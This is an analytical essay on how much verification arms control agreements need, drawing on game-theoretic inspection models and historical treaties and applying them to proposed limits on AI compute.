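# Demands for airtight verification as an obstacle to international agreements

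## What the disagreement is about

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to limit or give up some weapon or military activity. The states that sign one usually distrust each other, so each wants a way to check that the others are complying. Diplomats call this verification, and they have argued since the 1950s about how much of it an agreement needs. The question was an issue in the US Senate's 1999 vote against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and states still debate it for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system. Since 2023 it has also come up in arguments over whether states could agree to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

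Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks that perfect detection is possible. Amy Woolf (2011) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress, that no treaty is "100% verifiable". Even Paula DeSutter, a stern critic of loosely verified treaties who headed verification at the State Department from 2002 to 2009, agrees in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010). The disagreement is about how large a risk of undetected violations a government should accept, and what it should compare that risk with.

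### The two claims

One side holds that governments lose useful treaties by demanding near-perfect detection. This side compares a treaty with the no-agreement baseline, meaning what each state would do, and could see through its own intelligence, without one. If a government rejects a missile limit because its rival might hide twenty missiles, the rival is then free to build two hundred in the open. Secret building is also harder. Woolf notes that a cheater may have to construct or alter facilities to hide the work, which raises the cost and may leave the cheater less sure of the weapons' military value.

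Every treaty leaves some imaginable way to cheat, so a politician who treats any such gap as disqualifying can block every treaty, good or bad. In its preface to a 1985 book on verification by Allan Krass, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned that quarrels about verification often conceal quarrels about whether arms control is desirable at all. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects the same over AI. Some technical challenges to a monitoring scheme will expose real defects, while others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", meaning conditions added to make the deal fail.

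Those who demand strict verification argue that a weakly verified limit is worse than no limit, because it restrains only the party that intends to comply. In DeSutter's worst case, cheating is hard to detect, the partner has a record of deliberate violation, the terms seriously restrict the United States, and the United States has little ability to deny the cheater its gains. Without a treaty, both states build weapons and expect each other to, whereas under a treaty like this one state stops and may learn of the other's programme only after the military balance has shifted.

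False confidence makes matters worse, because a government that believes a treaty has removed a threat will treat its other defences as less urgent. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) uses the term "feel-good verification" for inspections that feed this belief. They have virtually no chance of finding a violation, but they reassure onlookers and may even encourage cheating. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that under weak monitoring a state may cheat simply because it expects the others to cheat and wants to do so first. Baker's reasoning assumes that the parties can tell the monitoring is weak, and that each either gains by cheating or fears being the only one to comply.

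Both claims can be true, but of different treaties. A government can lose by refusing an agreement its rival would have kept or by signing one its rival would have broken. Which danger is larger depends on how much a cheater could gain before discovery, how much the honest party gives up by complying, and how much each side would have known about the other without the agreement.

### From monitoring to deterrence

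People who say an agreement "can't be verified" may mean several things, because there are four steps between a satellite photograph and a state deciding not to cheat.

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification, strictly speaking, comes after it. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft 2014) describes verification as a political-level judgment about whether a party is complying, though Ifft, like many specialists, then uses the two words interchangeably. The judgment is necessary because the evidence seldom settles the matter. Ambiguities remain after analysts have sorted through images and signals, and the treaty text may not make clear whether the activity they have found is allowed. In Woolf's account, political leaders then decide whether it is a violation and whether it matters. The wording of the US government's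 formal compliance reports reflects this doubt. The Foreign Service Journal gives "likely violation" and "highly probable violation" as typical findings.

Critics of the 1970s treaties thought the treaties' defenders had skipped this step. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, lists among the period's false assumptions the belief that being able to observe an activity was much the same as being able to detect cheating.

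A government that finds a violation must then decide how to respond. It can complain privately, take the matter to a commission set up under the treaty, expand its own forces to offset the advantage, leave the treaty, or do nothing. DeSutter recalls the strategist Fred Iklé's question, "After Detection—What?", and the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that Washington had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961, so Moscow kept its gains. If that is right, better satellites would not have solved the problem.

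The purpose of the other steps is deterrence. A state holds back from cheating if it expects the harm from discovery and the response to outweigh the benefits of the violation. Deterrence therefore depends on the state's own estimate before it cheats. Imperfect monitoring can still deter, since a state planning to cheat cannot be sure which of its activities the other side will miss. But even excellent monitoring may not deter a state that expects no response. Critics often present worries about the response as worries about monitoring, although the two problems have largely different remedies.

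### What "good enough" has to specify

Detection probability is the chance that the monitoring side notices a given violation within a stated time. A figure such as 80 percent is meaningful only if the violation and the time are specified. A false alarm occurs when analysts mistake an innocent activity for a violation. Analysts who lower their threshold to catch fainter signs of cheating will also flag more ordinary factories and building sites.

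The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Two Ohio State University researchers considered this in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper on the nuclear arms treaty that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev had just concluded. They thought that Washington did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt before raising a suspicion with Moscow, and that the Soviet reply would itself be evidence, since a forthcoming answer would lower the suspicion and an evasive one would raise it.

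Detection is timely if it comes early enough for a useful response. Finding a breach after it has tipped the balance raises the detection rate but comes too late to help. A violation is significant if it is large enough to change the balance between the parties if it goes unanswered, which depends on the treaty's limit as well as the size of the breach. Thirty hidden missiles add a little over 1 percent to a permitted 2,250, but 30 percent to a permitted 100. DeSutter argues that cheating becomes more dangerous as treaties lower the limits, so deeper cuts may need stricter checking.

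### Adequate, effective and airtight

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. US officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the Carter administration conceded in a report that some cheating under the second SALT treaty might go undetected, but maintained that if a violation was big enough to alter the nuclear balance, the United States would discover it in time to react.

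Ronald Reagan's officials considered this standard too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even when doing so posed no military risk, and that the United States would suffer politically for letting it happen. They therefore asked for "effective" verification, which in principle also covered lesser violations that called for a political response. Woolf observes that in practice the two standards looked much alike, particularly when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

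Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator who advised Reagan, gave the best-known definition of effective verification. He was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that if the other side exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator the benefit. The wording comes from *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005) by David Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in the early 1990s. Nitze said he had high confidence in the INF measures, but not perfect confidence. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition and added that monitoring should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that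 posed no immediate risk to security. *The New START Verification Regime* (2020) still uses Nitze's definition. It is by Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

People who agree that verification should be "effective" still disagree about whether a particular treaty meets that standard. In *New START Verification* (May 2010), Greg Thielmann judged New START effectively verifiable. DeSutter called that assessment incorrect in July. Thielmann mainly considered whether each side could confirm that the other was keeping to the limits written into the treaty. DeSutter also considered Russia's record of violations, the difficulty of responding to a new one, and the loss of missile-test data that the United States had received under an earlier treaty.

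Airtight verification is a much stricter standard, under which the possibility of any plausible undetected violation is reason enough to refuse an agreement. The official definitions do not go that far, and neither does DeSutter's. Few people defend the standard by name, but critics apply it when they describe a feasible evasion and treat it as sufficient reason to vote no, without asking how large the violation would be, how long it would stay hidden or what it would achieve.

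An example from the Mershon Center paper shows how far apart the standards are. Suppose that the Soviet Union wanted to deploy a new type of missile secretly under the second SALT treaty. The programme would have to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment. American satellites and radars could reveal little about research, so the paper's calculation leaves it out. For each of the other four stages it assumes only an even chance of detection, a figure that the researchers considered well below the real one. The programme escapes only if the United States misses all four:

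0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

That is a 94 percent chance of detecting a programme that would take at least ten years. Detection at the deployment stage might come too late to be of much use, but the chance of detection without that stage is still 87.5 percent.

Given those odds, a government that applied Nitze's standard could reasonably sign the treaty if it was willing to respond to violations, but one that demanded airtight verification could not, because a 6 percent chance of escape remains. Better sensors would not meet the airtight standard either. Even with a 90 percent chance of detection at every stage, one programme in ten thousand would escape. The critic could also switch to a smaller violation, such as a few extra missiles of an existing type. These need no new development or testing, so they would have a 25 percent chance of escape on the original odds, but they would barely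 alter the balance between forces that each numbered in the thousands.

Multiplying the four chances together to get the Mershon figure of 6 percent is valid only if they are independent. If a single deception, such as a large underground complex, hid every stage at once, the chance of escaping detection could be as high as 50 percent. This objection is important to a government that wants effective verification, which would want to know how likely such a deception was. The answer would make no difference to a government that wants airtight verification, because it would already consider 6 percent too high.

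### Satellites and inspectors

The monitoring in that example relied on national technical means, the satellites, sensors and signals collection that a state uses without the other side's help. American and Soviet negotiators put the phrase into treaties from 1972 onward. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of Krass's book, points out that they never defined it. The United States did not want to discuss its more secret methods, and any method missing from a list might have lost the treaties' protection. Under that protection, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use concealment to defeat them. In Gottemoeller's illustration, Russia may not drape nets over its mobile missiles to hide them from satellites.

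States would run these systems with or without a treaty, so they would learn much of what the systems reveal anyway. A treaty adds a promise not to hide things and often a duty to supply information. Thielmann explains that New START required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new long-range missile left its factory at Votkinsk, which made an American satellite more likely to detect the movement.

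On-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a site in the inspected state, happens only by agreement. New START inspectors chose a missile at random. The hosts opened its front end and put a soft cover over the contents, and the inspectors counted the objects underneath. If the hosts said an object was a decoy, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear. This let them count warheads without learning how they were designed.

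DeSutter was unimpressed because the treaty set no warhead limit for each missile, so the United States could not infer from the count on one missile how many were on the next. Inspections also burden the host. Gottemoeller recalls that bases essentially had to stop operating while foreign inspectors were on site, sometimes for days. And inspectors see only the places they visit, while they are there. For everything else, The Foreign Service Journal notes, a state depends on satellites and other remote collection.

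### Why AI proposals count chips

Satellites are well suited to finding large installations, which is one reason that proposals for AI agreements usually concern chips. Anyone who holds a finished AI model can copy it, because it is a file, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, along with buildings, electricity and cooling. Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is complete. Baker concentrates on chip-intensive development because it looks comparatively easy to verify. The usual measure is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, counts as two. Compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Daley warns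 that better algorithms may let a developer reach a dangerous capability with a permitted amount of training, and that reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computing at the time of use, without a new training run. A state trying to evade a compute limit could therefore try to get more out of its declared chips, or it could run a covert project, secretly continuing prohibited AI development with hidden chips.

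## How often cheating must be caught for an agreement to be worth having

A state first decides whether to sign an agreement, and its partner, having signed, decides whether cheating is worth the risk. A short inequality describes each decision. The numbers below are invented, since no government knows the real ones, but they show how likely detection must be for a treaty to work, given what each side stands to gain or lose.

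### The cheater's calculation

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with a simple case of the problem, ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. Fare dodgers save the fare but pay a fine if an inspector comes, so dodging stops being worthwhile once the chance of meeting an inspector exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that threshold is only 5 percent. Avenhaus reports that Munich's actual figures roughly fit the formula.

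A state under a treaty faces the same kind of choice. Let G be its gain from a violation that nobody detects, L its net loss if the other side detects the violation and responds, and p the probability of detection. On average, cheating brings

(1 − p)G − pL

while complying brings zero. Cheating therefore does not pay once

p > G/(G + L).

Avenhaus derives this condition for arms control treaties in general. Diplomats have complained to game theorists that their models assume a state might cheat even after ratifying an agreement. Avenhaus answers that showing compliance is in a state's interest requires working out what the state would get by cheating.

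Suppose a state would lose four times as much from discovery as it would gain from a hidden violation, so that L = 4G. The threshold is G/5G, or 20 percent. If another state expects to gain twenty times as much from a secret programme as it would lose from discovery, so that G = 20L, its threshold is 20/21, or about 95 percent. A monitoring system with a 50 percent chance of catching a violation is more than enough to deter the first state but does not deter the second. Whether 50 percent is enough therefore depends on who is being deterred and from what.

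The formula also assumes that leaders care only about the average outcome. Leaders who dread exposure will be deterred by a lower chance of being caught, and leaders who think their survival depends on the forbidden weapon may cheat despite a higher one.

### Detection without a response

The loss L exists only if somebody imposes it, as Fred Iklé argued in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Iklé had already examined the possible consequences of a violation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. The memorandum considered the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

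Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out Iklé's reasoning at length. Iklé put little faith in world opinion, because people forget. The injured government might let a violation pass to protect other policies that looked more promising. Even if it reacted, it might only rebuild the forces it would have had without the agreement, so the cheater could think "heads you lose, tails we're even".

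Cheating is deterred only if the chance of catching it exceeds G/(G + L), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and L is the cheater's net loss if caught. If the response only cancels the gain, L is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, so no imperfect monitoring system can deter a state that expects nothing worse. Deterring such a state requires a response that leaves it worse off than if it had complied. Iklé thought that this response would also burden the injured side, which would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

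The cheater may also doubt that a response will come at all. Call its estimate of that chance r, and suppose that it keeps the whole gain if nobody responds. The condition for deterrence is then

p × r > G/(G + L).

If the state with L = 4G is sure that detected cheating will bring a response, the detection threshold stays at 20 percent. If it thinks a response is only half likely, the threshold rises to 40 percent. If it puts the chance at one in five, even certain detection will not deter it. Because the detection rate p is multiplied by the credibility of the response r, doubling r has the same effect as doubling p, and may cost less.

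By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, and Roberts notes that many of them had bodies for dealing with violations, which Iklé had not foreseen. But as treaties with many members spread, states had less incentive to respond to violations, because a violation often threatens only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in restoring Iraq's.

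### How the chances add up over time

Many violations take years, and each year gives the other side another chance to notice. If the chance of detection is 20 percent each year, a violation has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of going unnoticed for five years and a 67 percent chance of being detected in that time. A modest annual chance can therefore deter a state that would be put off by a moderate overall chance of getting caught. A state that would be put off only by a 95 percent chance is harder to deter, because at this rate the cumulative chance takes 14 years to reach that level.

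Like the Mershon Center's calculation, this one is correct only if the chances are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that the cheater has found a hiding place the monitors never examine, and that otherwise the monitors have a 40 percent chance of finding the violation each year. The chance of detection in the first year is still 20 percent, but over five years it rises to only 46 percent, and it can never exceed 50 percent however long the violation lasts.

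Baker recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear facilities, used to concentrate its inspections on sites that governments had declared. It repeatedly missed secret sites, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections. Visiting the declared sites more often would have done little to reveal the secret ones.

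The calculation is also not very reassuring when a cheater benefits quickly. A 20 percent annual chance of detection is about 11 percent over six months and 5 percent over three months. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the "critical time" as the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives.

Avenhaus models a case in which the cheater's gain grows steadily until discovery and the penalty is fixed. If a year of hidden cheating is worth twice the penalty, the cheater comes out ahead unless inspectors discover the cheating within six months. If the penalty is larger than a full year's gain, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is enough to deter cheating, and extra visits during the year only add chances for false alarms.

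The gains from cheating need not grow steadily. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the example of a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the most valuable theft is the one that completes the amount needed for a bomb. The important figure is then the total chance of detection before that theft. The same would be true of a covert AI project if most of its gain came with a single advance.

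### A limited number of visits

So far the detection probability has been a fixed number. In practice a cheater watches the inspectors and tries to work out when it is safe to act. Game theorists began to study this in the 1960s, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field back to the arms control problems of that decade. An early model by Melvin Dresher, also at RAND, appeared in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). It considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that could be nuclear tests.

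The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The state can violate the agreement once. It gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector arrives in the same period, and it can see whether the inspector has already come. If the inspector always came in the same period, the state could safely cheat in the other, so the timing has to be unpredictable. According to von Stengel, the best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second.

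The state then has two ways to cheat:

- It can violate at once. It succeeds two times in three and fails one time in three, for an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
- It can wait and violate only if the inspector has used up the visit. That happens one time in three, and the violation is then certain to succeed, so the average gain is again 1/3.

Since G and L are equal here, the deterrence threshold is 50 percent. One visit for two periods meets that threshold on average, but the state still expects to gain from cheating because it knows when the visit has been used. Raising the penalty from 1 to 4 cuts the average gain to 1/6 but does not eliminate it. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection, with a public random draw, instead of a fixed number of visits, so that the state would never know that no visits were left.

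A visit to a compliant state seems wasted, so an inspector that expected compliance would prefer to stay at home, and the state could then cheat. In the ordinary version of the game, both sides therefore act at random, and the state sometimes violates even while an inspection remains. In 1966 Michael Maschler proposed that the inspector announce the odds of inspection in advance and let a device like a roulette wheel decide, so that the inspector cannot back out. Von Stengel shows that the state then complies for as long as inspections remain, although the odds are the same as before. In the two-period case, the state cheats only in the second period, and only if the inspector has already used its visit.

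This is a reason to make inspections automatic. If a government has to make a political decision before each visit, the other side can hope that it will find a reason not to inspect.

### Opponents who want to stay hidden

Cryptographers reached a similar idea while working on a different problem. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell studied parties who want to compute a joint result from their private data without trusting one another. Existing methods either assumed that everybody would follow the instructions or protected against opponents who would do anything. The second kind gave much stronger guarantees, but few were efficient enough to use.

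Aumann and Lindell defined a "covert adversary" as one that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this fit parties in many business, political and diplomatic settings. Their methods guarantee that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other picks one at random to open and check. If one copy is rigged, the chance of discovery is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, it rises to 9/10. Under the weakest of their three definitions, the two-copy method takes only about twice the work of one that assumes honest participants.

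An arms treaty can borrow the principle that a fair chance of exposure may be enough to deter cheating, but it lacks some of the conditions that make the principle work so well in cryptography. Aumann and Lindell require that honest parties practically never be accused, since otherwise a real cheater could blame a malfunction. Under their strictest definition, a cheater who triggers detection also learns nothing and so gains nothing, whereas a state whose hidden missiles are discovered still has them.

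A country that detects cheating also has to convince others. In the original cryptographic model, a party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* describes a later version that gives the honest party a certificate it can publish. Governments have no evidence as conclusive as that certificate. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and that its failure to support the accusation convincingly led many friendly governments to distrust American evidence. Such distrust makes a joint response less likely, which lowers r even when the monitoring has worked.

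### False alarms

Some distrust of an alarm is reasonable, even if the sensors are good. Suppose that a monitoring agency watches 2,000 industrial sites, and that 20 of them conceal violations. The agency flags 90 percent of the guilty sites and 5 percent of the innocent ones. That produces 18 correct alarms and 99 false ones. By Bayes' rule, which combines the strength of the evidence with how common violations were to begin with, the chance that a flagged site is guilty is

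18/(18 + 99) = 15 percent.

A government that punished its partner after every alarm would usually be wrong. It could instead send the flagged sites for a second check with the same error rates. If the errors in the two checks were independent, about 16 guilty sites and 5 innocent ones would remain, and an accusation would be right about 77 percent of the time. But the second check would also clear some guilty sites, so only 81 percent of them would be caught, compared with 90 percent after one check. Independence is again a strong assumption, since a fertiliser plant that looks suspicious in one satellite image will probably look suspicious in the next.

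False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less attractive. If a complying state faces a probability a of a false alarm that costs it F, Avenhaus's condition amounts to

p > (G + aF)/(G + L).

With L = 4G, F = 2G and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20 to 24 percent. The more harshly a government treats an innocent partner, the less the partner gains by complying. False alarms also harm the inspecting side, which gives it a reason to check less often. Avenhaus finds that commitment is again the remedy, because if the inspector credibly announces a suitable threshold for raising an alarm, the state's best reply is to comply.

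### Whether to sign

A government that is considering a treaty has to allow for the possibility that deterrence will fail. Let q be the chance that the partner cheats, and d the chance of detecting the cheating in time to respond usefully. B is the benefit if both sides keep the agreement. H is the harm from cheating that the government does not detect in time, and h is the smaller harm from cheating that it does. All three are measured against having no agreement, which counts as zero. Signing is better when

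(1 − q)B > q[(1 − d)H + dh].

The left side is the benefit of restraint multiplied by the chance of getting it. The right side is the average harm from a cheating partner multiplied by the chance of having one.

If B = 10, H = 30, h = 3 and d = 0.5, the average harm when the partner cheats is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 3 = 16.5. With a 30 percent chance of cheating, the expected benefit is 7 and the expected harm is 4.95, so the government should sign. With a 50 percent chance, the benefit falls to 5 and the harm rises to 8.25, so it should refuse. Two senators who agree about the military stakes and how well the satellites detect cheating could therefore vote differently because they disagree about how likely the partner is to cheat.

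Better detection can make up for a less reliable partner, but only to a point. With the same B, H and h, signing requires the following:

| Chance that the partner cheats | Timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | None |
| 30% | More than about 25% |
| 50% | More than about 74% |
| 70% | More than about 95% |
| 80% | No level is enough |

In the first row, the partner is so likely to comply that the treaty is worth having even if the government would never detect a violation. In the last row, the expected harm from cheating exceeds the expected benefit even if the government would detect every violation.

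The table treats the partner's honesty as fixed, although it depends partly on the monitoring. Suppose the government sees a 70 percent chance that its partner would lose four times as much if caught cheating as it would gain if not caught, and a 30 percent chance that the partner would gain twenty times as much as it would lose. For simplicity, assume that the chance of timely detection is also the chance that the partner suffers the loss L. If that chance is below 20 percent, either kind of partner would cheat, so q is 100 percent and signing is a mistake. Just above 20 percent, the cautious kind starts to comply and q drops to 30 percent. Signing becomes worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 25 percent.

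In this example, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to make a bad treaty acceptable. Raising it to 95 percent deters no one else, though it still reduces the harm a determined cheater can do. The later gains would matter more if the partner could be deterred only by a high chance of detection, or if each side was tempted to cheat because it expected the other to.

A government should also examine the benefit B. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, pointed out that a Soviet Union seeking superiority might rationally accept a well-inspected agreement if new weapons were about to make some of its existing forces superfluous. It could comply fully while the United States gained little or even lost. Inspection also has drawbacks, including the secrets it may expose, and a government should subtract these from B before comparing the two sides.

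### When each claim is right

A government that demands near-perfect detection loses a useful treaty whenever the available detection rate is higher than the signing condition requires but lower than the government insists on. In the example with a 30 percent chance of cheating, the signing condition requires a detection rate of about 25 percent, and 50 percent is available. A government that insisted on 95 percent would give up an agreement worth 7 − 4.95 = 2.05 to it.

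A weakly verified limit is worse than no limit, as the opposing claim holds, when the expected harm from cheating exceeds the expected benefit of restraint. DeSutter's worst case fits this condition well. A record of deliberate violation suggests a high q, and cheating that is hard to detect means a low d. Terms that seriously restrict the honest side raise H, and a weak ability to deny the cheater its gains raises h.

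That claim also depends on hidden cheating being more harmful than open competition. If the choice is between twenty hidden missiles and two hundred open ones, H may be zero or even negative, and the likelihood of cheating is then no reason to refuse. False confidence raises H, but a government can lower it by keeping up its research and its ability to rearm. In the example with a 50 percent chance of cheating, lowering H from 30 to 15 reduces the expected harm from 8.25 to 4.5. The expected benefit is 5, so signing becomes the better choice without any improvement in detection.

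In this model, the airtight standard, which requires detecting every violation in time, is never the right one. If signing would be worthwhile with perfect detection, it would always still be worthwhile at some level of detection below 100 percent. If signing would not be worthwhile even with perfect detection, better verification would not change that.

Near-perfect detection can still be necessary when undetected cheating would be disastrous. If H is 1,000 instead of 30, a government that sees a 30 percent chance of cheating needs timely detection of about 98 percent. But H is the additional harm compared with having no agreement, so a government that cites a possible catastrophe to justify this standard has to show that the catastrophe would be more likely, or worse, if a treaty partner cheated than if a rival with no treaty did the same thing openly.

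## Why asking for more inspection can make agreement harder

More inspection makes violations easier to detect, but asking for it doesn't always improve a treaty. Inspectors who can see whether a factory makes banned missiles can also see what else it makes, how quickly, and where a bomb would do the most damage. A state may therefore refuse to let them in even if it intends to keep the agreement.

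### Enough for one side, safe for the other

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom save the cost of an arms race by negotiating the outcome it would produce. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state could dispel the fear by opening its territory to the other side. They develop a theory of why states so rarely open up enough.

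In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. If the watching state sees signs of arming, it can build up its own forces, impose sanctions or attack. The state that might arm can stay closed, which leaves its rival with only satellites and spies, or open itself to cooperative monitoring such as inspections. If one ignores the model's discount on future payoffs, secret arming does not pay when

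[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k.

Here λ is the chance that the secret work produces a weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and is therefore the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is the value of the new weapon compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from trying.

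With the invented values S = 10, W = 40 and k = 1, if the work has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, cheating stops being worthwhile once τ reaches about 22 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, τ must reach about 63 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly, or that would greatly change the balance, need closer watching.

Besides this minimum, there is a maximum, because access makes the inspecting state stronger. If inspections revealed enough, that state might do better by attacking, or by using what it had learned to race, than by keeping the agreement. The other state would foresee this and refuse. Suppose the minimum is 63 percent. No treaty is possible if the highest safe level is 50 percent. If it is 75 percent, any level from 63 to 75 percent would serve both states, but a government that insisted on 95 percent would get no treaty.

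In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, no matter how tempting the weapon was or how slowly the other side could respond to it. Perfect monitoring would expose a cheater at once, leaving it no better off than if it had armed without a treaty. This assumes that the honest side would respond just as quickly under a treaty as without one. Critics of arms control doubt that, since a government may have closed its production lines or may hesitate to accuse a treaty partner.

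### Battleships, palaces and a factory gate

The theory predicts a treaty without inspections where satellites and spies are good enough, a treaty with inspections where the necessary access is safe, and no treaty otherwise. Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods of history.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about one somehow. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because reservists could quickly become soldiers and an airliner factory could switch to making bombers. Limits on these would have required inspectors. Allied supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown that such inspection could work, but Britain would not accept it at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France found out, it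 might stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so because Saddam Hussein feared for his safety. To be thorough, inspectors had to visit the palaces where he lived and question officials from the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also organised his protection. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

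Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That is a strong claim, since a government that wanted Saddam gone might not have settled for disarming him. But the case does show that refusing inspection is weak evidence of cheating.

The third period is the Cold War, and its clearest example is the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere". This proposal produced no inspections, and the United States eventually realised that it could not accept the terms itself, because Soviet inspectors would learn about American stealth technology and radar. From 1986 it asked for access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.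 Soviet leaders, meanwhile, decided that their generals had been protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength. Both sides could now accept inspections, although the Americans understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations.

These arms races account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are important cases. That figure does not show how much of the spending better-designed inspections could have prevented. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the technical problem matters only once rivals are open to a deal in principle, and judges that they currently are not.

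### Missiles, microbes and data centres

The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which determines how much else the inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 weapons technologies by these properties, and the table shows four of them, along with Daley's view of AI data centres.

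| Technology | Military and civilian uses | Spread through armed forces and industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Treaties, at first without inspections |
| Warships | Easy to tell apart | Wide | Treaties checked by national intelligence |
| Production of nuclear material | Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
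| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hard to tell apart | Wide | A ban without verification |
| AI data centres | Building easy to see, use hard to tell | Wide | No agreement yet |

In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets looked different, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success, whereas Vaynman and Volpe think satellites had little to do with it. Better satellites and the clearer difference between missiles and space rockets may both have helped, so the episode doesn't clearly support either explanation.

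The nuclear example shows that states will accept intrusive inspection if it reveals little beyond what it is meant to check. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but such plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about wider military secrets. Biotechnology lacks this separation. As Daley notes, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

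Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be as hard to control as biotechnology, because military and civilian systems will look alike and be everywhere. Daley is somewhat more hopeful about data centres, because large ones are easy to see. But a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power.

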